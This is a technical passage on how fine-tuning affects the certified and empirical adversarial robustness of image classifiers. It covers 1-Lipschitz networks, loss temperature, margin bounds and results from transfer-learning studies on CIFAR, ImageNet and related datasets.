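Accuracy rises from 80 to 100 percent because image 5 is now correct. Certified accuracy falls from 80 to 40 percent at 36/255, since only images 1 and 2 still have a margin above 0.20, and from 40 percent to zero at 108/255. The bound stays at 1, so a user who checked only accuracy and the bound would think the model had improved. Every certificate is valid, but Brau and colleagues describe a classifier with valid but tiny certificates as certifiable but not robust.

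### Limits set by the new data

The new dataset limits how large the certified radii can be before training begins. The certified balls around two images with different predicted classes cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most the distance between the images. A network can certify both at 108/255 only if they are at least 0.85 apart. Halving the contrast of the images halves the distances between them, and therefore the largest possible radii.

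The bound doesn't prevent a network from learning the new classes. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions. But the margins of that function may be tiny.

Linear probing has a stricter limit because the frozen layers fix the features h(x). If these layers are 1-Lipschitz, the radius formula for a new last layer gives, for two classes i and j, the distance from h(x) to the plane where the two scores are equal. If the network assigns images x and x′ to i and j, then h(x) and h(x′) lie on opposite sides of that plane, so the images' certified radii add up to at most ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

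For example, two images from different classes might be 5 apart but differ mainly in a detail that didn't matter for the original task, so the frozen layers map them to features only 0.1 apart. A new last layer may well classify both correctly, but it cannot certify both at a radius above 0.05. Full fine-tuning can move the features further apart because it also changes the earlier layers.

### How the loss sets the margins

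A network without a Lipschitz limit can lower the usual cross-entropy loss by making all its scores larger. Béthune and colleagues proved that if training drives this loss to zero, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without bound. In their test on MNIST, the largest spectral norm among the layers grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed around 99 percent.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its scores in this way. Its cross-entropy loss has a minimum above zero, and widening the margins of some images can narrow those of others. The loss function determines how training balances these margins.

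With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin M of the true class:

loss = log(1 + exp(−τ(M − u))).

Here the temperature τ multiplies the scores, and training subtracts the offset u from the true class's score. Ordinary cross-entropy has τ = 1 and u = 0. Many papers divide by the temperature instead, so their high temperature is a low one here.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly an image affects the next training step. Its size is τ / (1 + exp(τ(M − u))), which is at most τ. The hinge loss, max(0, m − M), has a slope of size 1 until the margin M reaches a target m, and 0 after that. The table gives the slope at four margins as a share of its maximum size.

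| Loss | M = 0 | M = 0.2 | M = 0.5 | M = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 8 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 8, u = 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Hinge, m = 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With τ = 8 and no offset, an image has almost no influence on training once its margin reaches 0.5. Training then concentrates on errors and near-errors, which helps accuracy but leaves many margins too small for the larger radii. With τ = 1, the loss's slope changes little with the margin, so training widens large margins almost as much as it corrects mistakes. An offset or a hinge target near √2 · ε keeps the slope high until the image has the margin it needs for a certificate at ε.

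Béthune and colleagues also showed that as τ grows, the trained network approaches the highest possible training accuracy. As τ shrinks towards zero, minimizing the loss becomes equivalent to maximizing the average margin, with the margins of wrong answers counted as negative. A network can maximize this average while making many mistakes.

They illustrate this with 40 points on a line, 20 in each class. One class is at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. To maximize the average margin, a 1-Lipschitz score has to rise by 3 from each point of the first class to the next point of the second. It can then fall by at most 1 before the following point, so it climbs overall along the line. Any single threshold therefore classifies at most slightly more than half of the points correctly. A zigzag score would classify all 40 points correctly and certify each at a radius of 0.5,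 but its average margin would be only about a third as large.

Other losses, such as HKR, combine the two aims. The HKR loss is −M + α · max(0, m − M), where M is an image's margin. The first term encourages a larger margin on every image, and α sets the extra weight on images whose margin is below the target m.

EMMA, the loss that Hu and colleagues introduced with LiResNet, raises the scores of the wrong classes before computing cross-entropy. To the score of each wrong class i it adds ε_i · K_yi, the most that class i could gain on the true class y within a distance ε_i. For a correctly classified image, ε_i is the distance that the current margin certifies against class i, up to a maximum that the user sets. With two classes, the adjusted scores of such an image tie exactly until the certified distance reaches the maximum, so the loss's slope stays at half its largest size until then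 and declines afterwards.

Lai and colleagues designed their logit annealing loss for networks that cannot have wide margins everywhere. It applies an offset and a temperature, then multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the resulting probability of the true class. With β = 5, this factor is 0.59 for an image with p = 0.1, 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. Images with wide margins therefore have almost no influence on training, which leaves more room to widen the other images' margins.

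### The same bound with different losses

Béthune and colleagues trained the same small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network, with 1.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures. Their certificates divide the margin by 2 instead of √2 because their networks limit the Lipschitz constant of each class's score separately. The table gives percentages of the test images, and its last column is accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack.

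| τ | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Under attack at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

All six networks have the same bound, but certified accuracy at radius 108/255 ranges from 2 to 30 percent. The best temperature is 2 at radius 36/255, 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255.

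Accuracy under attack varies much less than certified accuracy. At τ = 8, the network certified only 2.0 percent of the images at 108/255, but 38.8 percent were correct under attack at that radius, nearly as many as at τ = 1. The gap between the two figures was 37 points, compared with 11 at τ = 1. Stronger attacks might lower accuracy under attack, but a collapse in certified accuracy after fine-tuning may still be mostly a loss of provable guarantees rather than actual robustness.

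Béthune and colleagues warn against comparing two methods from a single training run of each, because each method has a curve of possible trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. The same applies to comparing one model before and after fine-tuning. If certified accuracy falls while clean accuracy rises, the new loss may have moved the model to a different point on the same curve, or the new data may have made the whole curve worse. Fine-tuning at several loss temperatures would distinguish these two explanations.

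In a more extreme experiment, they gave the CIFAR-100 images random labels and trained a 1-Lipschitz network to memorize them. With cross-entropy at τ = 256, the network fitted 99.9 percent of the training images and certified 38.2 percent at 36/255. With HKR, it fitted 99.8 percent and certified 91 percent. The computed Lipschitz bound was 1.002 in both cases. On new images, both networks were 1 percent accurate, which is chance level for 100 classes, and certified none. Certified accuracy on the training set of a fine-tuning run therefore indicates little about certified accuracy on new images, especially when the training set is small enough to memorize.

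The training radius also matters at large scale. Hu and colleagues trained two versions of LipNeXt with two billion parameters on ImageNet, setting EMMA's maximum radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The version for ε = 36/255 reached 57.0 percent clean accuracy and 41.2 percent certified accuracy at that radius. For the ε = 1 version, the figures were 41.0 and 22.4 percent. Both versions have L = 1, but training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

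### Fine-tuning with plain cross-entropy

Standard fine-tuning scripts use cross-entropy with τ = 1 and no offset. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that these defaults hurt accuracy more than certified robustness for a 1-Lipschitz network with inputs between 0 and 1. Accuracy was 12 points lower with τ = 1 than with τ = 8, but certified accuracy at 108/255 was 27 points higher. Béthune and colleagues blame the default temperature for part of the poor accuracy that researchers often attribute to 1-Lipschitz networks.

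This underfitting gets worse with more classes. Suppose the new task has 1,000 classes, and the true class scores 1.41 while all the others score 0. The network then certifies the image at radius 1, but plain cross-entropy assigns the true class a probability of only 0.4 percent. The loss is 5.5, not far below the 6.9 for random guessing. The gradient on the wrong classes is also spread almost evenly over all 999, whereas the certificate depends only on the runner-up. Raising τ concentrates the gradient on the highest-scoring wrong classes.

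The effective temperature also depends on how the script scales the input. Multiplying the scores by τ has the same effect on the loss as training a network whose Lipschitz bound is τ. Under plain cross-entropy, the DEEL tutorial's network, with L = 5.2, therefore behaves roughly like a 1-Lipschitz network at τ = 5.2. In the CIFAR-10 table, certified accuracy at 108/255 was 13.1 percent at τ = 4 and 2.0 percent at τ = 8. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and are not rescaled, plain cross-entropy on a 1-Lipschitz network acts like τ = 255. Changing one preprocessing line in a fine-tuning script could therefore determine whether the network has useful certificates or almost none.

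Fine-tuning without an offset that the original training used can also shrink margins. In the table of slopes, removing the offset of 0.6 at τ = 8 lowers the slope of the loss at a margin of 0.5 from 0.69 to 0.02. Images with that margin then have little influence on training, so updates that correct other images can shrink these images' margins while barely raising the loss.

Béthune and colleagues tested whether the effects of an earlier loss persist. They trained 12 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, for 200 epochs at a fixed loss temperature τ, then gradually doubled or halved τ over another 200 epochs. The resulting trade-off between accuracy and average margin seemed to depend only on the final temperature. For example, one network that went from τ = 1 to 2 and another that went from 4 to 2 had validation accuracies of 77.5 and 77.2 percent.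 They predicted the same class for 93.5 percent of the validation images, so they shared many of their mistakes.

This is close to fine-tuning with a new loss, though the data stayed the same. It suggests that a network trained for wide margins will lose them if fine-tuning uses a high temperature for long enough, and that one with narrow margins can regain them at a lower temperature. Fine-tuning runs are usually much shorter than 200 epochs, so in a real run the margins might change only part of the way. Some networks at high temperatures, such as one that went from 8 to 16, needed more epochs to catch up. Changing τ also rescales the gradients, so Béthune and colleagues recommend halving the learning rate whenever τ doubles.

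### How far old certificates can fall

A user may also want to know what fine-tuning did to the certificates on the original data. The size of the weight changes gives a limit. Suppose layer k computes an activation of W_k h + b_k, where the activation is 1-Lipschitz, and suppose every layer is 1-Lipschitz both before and after fine-tuning. Let ΔW_k and Δb_k be the changes to its weights and biases, and let h_{k−1}(x) be the input that the layer received before fine-tuning. Then the scores F before and F′ after fine-tuning satisfy

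‖F′(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ D(x) = Σ_k (‖ΔW_k‖ · ‖h_{k−1}(x)‖ + ‖Δb_k‖).

To prove this, we replace the old layers with the new ones one at a time, starting from the last. When we replace layer k, the layers before it are still the old ones, so its input is h_{k−1}(x) and its output changes by at most ‖ΔW_k‖ · ‖h_{k−1}(x)‖ + ‖Δb_k‖. The layers after it are already new and 1-Lipschitz, so they cannot enlarge this change. Summing these bounds over all layers gives D(x).

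A change of D in the scores lowers the predicted class's lead by at most √2 · D and the certified radius by at most D, by the same argument that proves the certificate theorem. If the old radius r was larger than D, the network still predicts the same class, with a radius of at least r − D.

For a network with 20 layers, weight changes of spectral norm 0.001 in each layer, layer inputs of length 30 and no bias changes, D = 20 · 0.001 · 30 = 0.6. That would be enough to remove every certificate at 108/255 with no spare margin. An input length of 30 is realistic because a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28 if its 3,072 values have a typical size of 0.5, and layers with ordinary activations and no biases cannot increase that length.

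The change can come very close to this limit. If each of the 20 layers is a rotation in the same plane and fine-tuning turns each by another 0.001 radians, each matrix changes by 0.001 in spectral norm. The total rotation changes by 0.02 radians, which moves a vector of length 30 by 0.59999. Fine-tuning will rarely align the changes this well, so the typical loss of radius should be much smaller.

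Recomputing the radii takes little compute, so this limit is mainly useful when the old images are no longer available or when a user wants to restrict fine-tuning in advance. In the example, the limit guarantees a loss of radius below 36/255 only if each layer's weights change by at most about 0.00024 in spectral norm. The limit is most informative when only biases change, because it then doesn't depend on the length of the input. If the biases of each of 20 layers move by 0.005, no certificate on any image can shrink by more than 0.1. Subtracting the average pixel value from the input also tightens the limit, since it shortens the input vectors without changing L.

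For ordinary full fine-tuning, the limit becomes useless almost immediately. In the earlier 1,024 by 1,024 example, the first Adam step changes the weights by at least 0.032 in spectral norm. If the weights of all 20 layers change by that much, D is about 19, far more than any radius the network could be expected to certify. The limit also compares only scores for the same classes, so it gives no radii for a new task with a new last layer.

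### Fine-tuning experiments

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a 1-Lipschitz classifier on new data and reported its certified accuracy before and after. Researchers have fine-tuned other kinds of certified models. For example, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) took randomized-smoothing classifiers trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. *CertViT* (2023) instead starts from an ordinary pre-trained vision transformer, replaces its attention with a Lipschitz-continuous version and lowers the network's Lipschitz bound while trying to preserve its accuracy.

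The closest direct evidence comes from *LipSim*, in which Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 1-Lipschitz network for judging how similar images look. They built it from 27 SLL layers and first trained it on ImageNet to reproduce the outputs of DreamSim, an unconstrained similarity model. They then fine-tuned it with a hinge loss on NIGHT, a dataset in which people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference image.

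The network maps each image to a vector f(x) of length 1, and the variation whose vector has the smaller cosine distance to the reference's vector is its answer. The certificate covers changes to the reference image only. If M is the difference between the two distances and x₀ and x₁ are the variations, the certified radius is

r = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖.

This is the formula for a new last layer, with the vectors of the two variations in place of the rows for two classes. It requires vectors of length exactly 1, so the network shortens longer vectors. It must abstain when a vector is shorter than 1, because lengthening it could break the bound. The network never had to abstain on NIGHT, but it could on another dataset, even with the same weights.

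Ghazanfari and colleagues report results for several hinge targets m. They also tested the fine-tuned networks, without further training, on BAPPS, a similar dataset with different image distortions. The table gives percentages, and random guessing would score 50 percent in the accuracy column.

| Test data | Hinge target | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
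|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHT | 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| NIGHT | 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |
| BAPPS | 0.2 | 73.5 | 30.0 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| BAPPS | 0.5 | 74.3 | 31.2 | 15.1 | 6.8 |

On NIGHT, raising the hinge target from 0.2 to 0.5 doubled certified accuracy at 108/255 and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. The fine-tuning loss thus had a large effect on the certificates, as the loss did in the experiments on training from scratch.

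Changing the dataset mattered even more. With a target of 0.5, accuracy was 9 points lower on BAPPS than on NIGHT, but certified accuracy at 36/255 was 35 points lower, less than half as high. Part of the difference is because BAPPS is harder. DreamSim itself scored 96.2 percent on NIGHT and 78.5 percent on BAPPS. Fine-tuning on BAPPS might also have recovered some of the margins, but the experiment did not include it. Ghazanfari and colleagues give no certified scores from before the fine-tuning on NIGHT, so we cannot tell from the table whether that fine-tuning raised or lowered them.

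Attacks reduced accuracy far less than the certificates allowed for. On NIGHT, a strong attack with ε = 0.5 lowered one network's accuracy from 85.6 to 82.9 percent. The 85.6 percent matches the accuracy of the version with a hinge target of 0.2, which had a certified accuracy of only 11.2 percent at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42. DreamSim, which has no Lipschitz limit, fell from 96.2 to 46.3 percent under the same attack.

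### Robust overfitting

Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and the wide margins a network learns on a small training set may not carry over to new images. Robust overfitting is a fall in robustness on test images when a model fits its training set too closely. Hu and colleagues saw it in LipNeXt when they enlarged the network without adding data. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, in percent.

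| Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The larger network gained 3.5 points of accuracy and 2 points of certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lost 2.6 points at the largest. The layers are orthogonal in both networks, so the change comes from the margins. The difference at 72/255 is 0.4 points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images, and may be noise. Hu and colleagues write that certified accuracy fell as they scaled the network up further, and attribute this to the dataset's small size. Adding images from a generative model to the training set raised the larger network's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3 to 54.9 percent. Generated images might also help in fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues trained from scratch.

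Lowering the temperature is a less demanding precaution. Béthune and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,000 images, 2 percent of the training set. Accuracy was 37.8 percent at τ = 8 and 38.5 percent at τ = 1. Certified accuracy at 108/255 was 9.2 percent at τ = 8 and 20.0 percent at τ = 1. The lower temperature had reduced accuracy by 12 points with the full training set, but it did not reduce accuracy with 1,000 images.

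## How much robustness do adversarially trained models lose when fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on clean images can remove almost all of its robustness. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) started with a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After they fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 94.2 percent on clean images and 3.9 percent under attack. When they instead trained only a new last layer, accuracy was 70.9 percent on clean images and 42.2 percent under attack.

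Engineers have reasons to fine-tune adversarially trained networks even if they don't care about attacks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary starting networks on 12 classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation. The robust ones consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. This result is about performance on clean images of the new task, so it doesn't show whether robustness survives fine-tuning.

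Most of the studies below limit an attack by the largest change to any single colour value rather than by Euclidean distance. At ε = 8/255, an attacker may change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The resulting perturbation can have a Euclidean length of √3072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about four times the largest radius at which Lai and colleagues certify robustness. These studies' robustness percentages are therefore not comparable with the certified accuracies of Lipschitz-bounded networks.

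### Why clean images do not protect robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes a loss on clean images, so two sets of weights that give the same scores on those images have the same loss, even if only one resists attacks. The ordinary architecture of an adversarially trained network doesn't stop the optimizer from reaching weights that are vulnerable to attack.

Fine-tuning can also favour the fragile settings. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model from earlier work in which each input has one feature strongly linked to the label and many weakly linked to it. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and the strong feature equals y for 95 percent of inputs and −y for the rest. Another 100 features each have mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 percent accurate. One that averages the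 weak features is 99.9 percent accurate, because the average has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1.

If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6, the strong feature keeps its sign, so the first classifier is still 95 percent accurate. The average of the weak features moves to −0.3y, and the second classifier is right for about 0.1 percent of inputs. Adversarial training with this budget would make the classifier rely on the strong feature, and fine-tuning on clean data would then move the weights towards the weak ones, since that lowers the loss.

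Li and colleagues also derive from the model that updating more weights makes a classifier more vulnerable, but their experiments are better evidence than this derivation. According to their formula, if fine-tuning updates k of a classifier's d weights, the classifier can reach 99 percent accuracy with features of mean 2.33/√(k + d), so a larger k lets it rely on weaker features. The derivation treats each updated weight as if it multiplied a new, independent feature, but in their setup the update doubles existing weights. If k = d, it doubles all of them, which changes no decision, so the required mean stays at 2.33/√d.

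### Robustness falls as more layers are trained

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of clean training from the effect of new data. They divided adversarially trained 32-layer Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks of layers, reset the last few blocks to random values and retrained those blocks on clean images from the same dataset. Before retraining, the CIFAR-10 network was 87.3 percent accurate on clean images and 45.8 percent accurate under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack at ε = 8/255.

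Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining the last block or two of an adversarially trained network kept its robustness and even raised it slightly. When they retrained more blocks, robustness dropped suddenly. The images came from the same dataset throughout, so a change of data cannot explain the drop. The researchers concluded that the robustness of such networks comes mainly from the features their earlier layers compute.

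In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with new data. They adversarially trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They also trained a 28-layer network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In both cases, they fine-tuned the last blocks on clean images and froze the rest. Adversarial training used seven attack steps and testing used 100, both at ε = 8/255.

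Accuracy on the new task rose steadily with the number of trained blocks. Robustness first rose, then fell quickly and ended close to zero. Chen and colleagues attribute the early rise to accuracy, since a network can't be robust on an image it already misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.2 percent with four trained blocks and 90.8 percent with eight, while accuracy under attack fell from 25.2 to 18.5 percent. Chen and colleagues had already frozen some of the batch normalization parameters in these runs, which helps robustness.

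### A new last layer on frozen features

Training only the last layer keeps more robustness but usually lowers accuracy. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred their adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 this way, it was 72.1 percent accurate on clean images and 17.7 percent accurate under attack. With an ordinary CIFAR-100 network as the source, the figures were 83.1 and 0 percent, so the robustness came entirely from the source.

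In another test, they split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes, adversarially trained a network on one half, and trained new last layers on clean images. Accuracy under attack was 25.2 percent on the original 50 classes and 15.9 percent on the other 50. They compare the average of these results with the 22.8 percent reached by adversarial training on all 100 classes, and conclude that the transferred network matches it. The comparison favors the transferred network, because choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100.

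They also started from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at ε = 5/255, which had 59.1 percent accuracy on clean images and about 27 percent under attack. With a new last layer for CIFAR-10, it reached 88.3 percent on clean images and 22.7 percent under the same kind of attack. The same architecture, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, reached 53.1 percent under attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 15.2 percent with transfer and 29.5 percent with adversarial training. Transfer kept most of the source model's robustness but fell far short of adversarial training on the new data.

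Shafahi and colleagues found that training several new layers, instead of one, on top of an ordinary ImageNet network only appeared to make it more robust. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 under projected gradient descent rose from 0 percent with no extra layers to 6.6 percent with five, but Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works directly on the class scores, reduced it to 0 percent. They suspected that the larger network fitted its training images so closely that the loss became flat, leaving projected gradient descent without a useful gradient. Networks built on robust features kept their robustness under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often produces a close fit, so testing with a single gradient attack can overstate the remaining robustness.

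### When frozen features stay robust on new data

Nern and colleagues proved how the robustness of frozen features limits what a new last layer can lose. Let g(x) be the features, W the matrix of the last layer with rows W_i, and F(x) = Wg(x) the scores. If the network predicts class y for x, the prediction cannot change under a perturbation δ as long as

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ < (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖W_y − W_j‖ for every other class j.

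This is the certificate for a new last layer on a Lipschitz-bounded network, but with the actual change in the features instead of the proven limit K · ‖δ‖. An adversarially trained network has no useful K, so this version requires finding the largest change in the features separately for each image.

Nern and colleagues searched for the largest feature change with projected gradient descent, which can only underestimate it, so their check does not certify robustness. The theorem would give a certificate if a verifier could bound the feature change from above. For the model transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 13.4 percent of test images met the theorem's condition, and all of these withstood the attack. Overall, 42.2 percent of test images withstood it.

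Their other theorem concerns the loss. Let S be the average over the images of the largest change that an attack can cause in the features. Then the average cross-entropy loss rises under attack by at most

2 · max_i ‖W_i‖ · S.

In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the longest row of W had length 4.4 and S was 0.98, so the theorem allows the loss to rise by up to 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74. Penalizing large weights during training reduced the longest row to 2.1 and the rise in loss to 0.46. Nern and colleagues take this as an argument for the penalty, but some of the improvement may come from smaller scores alone, since shrinking all the scores by the same factor shrinks differences in the loss without changing any prediction.

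Estimating S doesn't require labels, so a user can do it on the new images before training anything. Nern and colleagues did this for two source models, one adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, which contains photographs of six kinds of scenery. They attacked with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 source and 1/255 for the ImageNet source. The table gives S on the new images before fine-tuning, and accuracy in percent as clean / under attack.

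| Source | New task | S | New last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |

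Whether full fine-tuning or training only a new last layer kept more robustness depended on the source dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the source, S was 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and about 1 or 2 on the new images, and training only a new last layer kept much more robustness than full fine-tuning. With ImageNet as the source, S rose from 1.27 on ImageNet to 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Training only a new last layer then kept little or no robustness, and full fine-tuning on clean images produced a more robust network.

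Nern and colleagues suggest that the shift in the data is responsible. They had enlarged images of 32 by 32 or 28 by 28 pixels to 256 by 256, and the enlarged images consist of smooth or constant patches that rarely occur in ordinary photographs. The source network had learned to resist attacks only on ordinary photographs. On Intel Image, whose images are 150 by 150, S was much smaller and the network kept almost all of its robustness under both methods.

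Training the last layer first and then all layers gave the best robustness for the ImageNet source, at 44.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 73.9 percent on Fashion-MNIST. For the CIFAR-100 source, the same method gave only 1.4 percent on CIFAR-10. S did not predict the outcome of full fine-tuning, as expected, since full fine-tuning changes the features that S describes.

The 42.2 percent in the first row is far above the 17.7 percent that Shafahi and colleagues measured for a new last layer with the same source and target datasets and the same ε, although clean accuracy was almost equal in the two studies. The studies used different source networks and attack settings, so their absolute figures are hard to compare.

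### Models that were never adversarially trained

Robustness to very small attacks can also fade during fine-tuning when the starting model was not adversarially trained. Li and colleagues fine-tuned such a model, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, using seven methods on five datasets. They attacked the models repeatedly during fine-tuning, with ε = 1/255 and 15 steps. With four of the methods, accuracy on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, reached about 90 percent within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25 percent around step 400 and then fell to about 10 percent.

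For each method, Li and colleagues collected the pairs of clean and robust accuracy that no other point in the run beat on both measures, and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. Training only the biases gave the largest area on the easier tasks, with 0.21 on CIFAR-10 against an average of 0.12 over the seven methods. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules around the attention layers, did best on Caltech-256, a dataset of bird species and a dataset of dog breeds. Its area was 0.34 on Caltech-256 and 0.09 on the dog dataset, against averages of 0.27 and 0.06. Those areas are about 24 and 57 percent above average, respectively, but the paper's abstract and text give the larger percentage for Caltech-256.

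In their tests, full fine-tuning was close to or below average on every dataset, and training only a new last layer was always below average. Nern and colleagues got different results with their CIFAR-100 source, but an ordinary network has few robust features that freezing could preserve.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on one style of image, such as photographs or clip art, and tested them on other styles. Accuracy on the other styles rose and then roughly levelled off, without the trade-off seen under attack. It averaged 73 percent with full fine-tuning and 61 percent with only a new last layer trained. A model can therefore stay accurate on unusual images while losing its resistance to attacks.

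Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested image corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, not adversarial attacks. They argued that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights, and that robustness from the architecture should survive fine-tuning better. They compared ResNet-50 networks trained on artificially altered images with a Swin transformer of similar size without such training. With frozen ImageNet features, both kinds kept useful robustness. For example, noise lowered object-detection performance by 36 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50, 16 percent for the best ResNet-50 trained on altered images and 18 percent for the Swin transformer.

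When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned all layers, the Swin transformer lost the least performance under corruption in both object detection and segmentation. On CIFAR-10, the specially trained ResNets were no more robust than the ordinary one. These results partly support the argument, but the study compared only two families of architecture, and the benefit it found was an average over corruptions. A Lipschitz parameterization sets a proven limit on sensitivity to input changes that holds for all inputs.

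Yamada and Otani also tested four ResNet-50s that were adversarially trained with Euclidean perturbation budgets from 0.1 to 5. The network with a budget of 0.1 lost the least accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, but it lost the most performance on corrupted images after fine-tuning for detection and segmentation. They conclude that adversarial training does not help corruption robustness transfer. However, the evidence is mixed, because networks trained with larger budgets had smaller relative losses after fine-tuning, though they also performed worse on clean images.

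### Keeping features close to the source

Shafahi and colleagues tried to combine the accuracy of full fine-tuning with the robustness of frozen features. They added a penalty to the loss:

loss(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖,

where z(x) contains the features just before the last layer and z₀(x) the features that the original robust network computed for the same image. They first trained the new last layer alone, then all weights. A large λ holds the features near the original ones, and a tiny λ amounts to plain fine-tuning. The table shows the results for the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, in percent.

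| λ | Accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.0025 | 81.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.005 | 79.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 18.6 |
| Features frozen | 72.1 | 17.7 |

With λ = 0.005, the network kept as much robustness as with frozen features and was 7 points more accurate, though 10 points less accurate than with almost no penalty. The method needs no attacks during fine-tuning and can compute the original features once and store them. But the penalty compares features only on clean images, so it does not directly control how the new features respond to perturbed images, and the evidence that it preserves robustness is empirical.

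The penalty worked best when the dataset stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images, which raised its accuracy from 59.9 to 61.7 percent and its accuracy under attack from 22.8 to 23.4 percent. Clean fine-tuning can therefore improve a robust network slightly if something keeps its features from changing much.

### Freezing batch normalization

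Batch normalization affects robustness even in layers that the user has frozen. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the means and standard deviations from the original training in the frozen layers, and of keeping the original scales and shifts in the trained layers instead of letting the optimizer update them. They fine-tuned on clean images without any other remedy. The table gives accuracy / accuracy under attack, in percent.

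| Frozen parameters | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 8 blocks | CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.2 / 14.4 | 95.3 / 3.9 |
| Scales and shifts | 90.7 / 17.4 | 95.2 / 4.9 |
| Stored statistics | 90.9 / 14.9 | 95.2 / 9.2 |
| Both | 90.8 / 18.5 | 94.9 / 11.5 |

Keeping the old statistics more than doubled robustness on house numbers but barely changed it on CIFAR-10. This may be because new statistics can raise the Lipschitz constant of a frozen layer, and house numbers look less like the source images than CIFAR-10 images do. Chen and colleagues did not measure these constants, so this explanation is untested.

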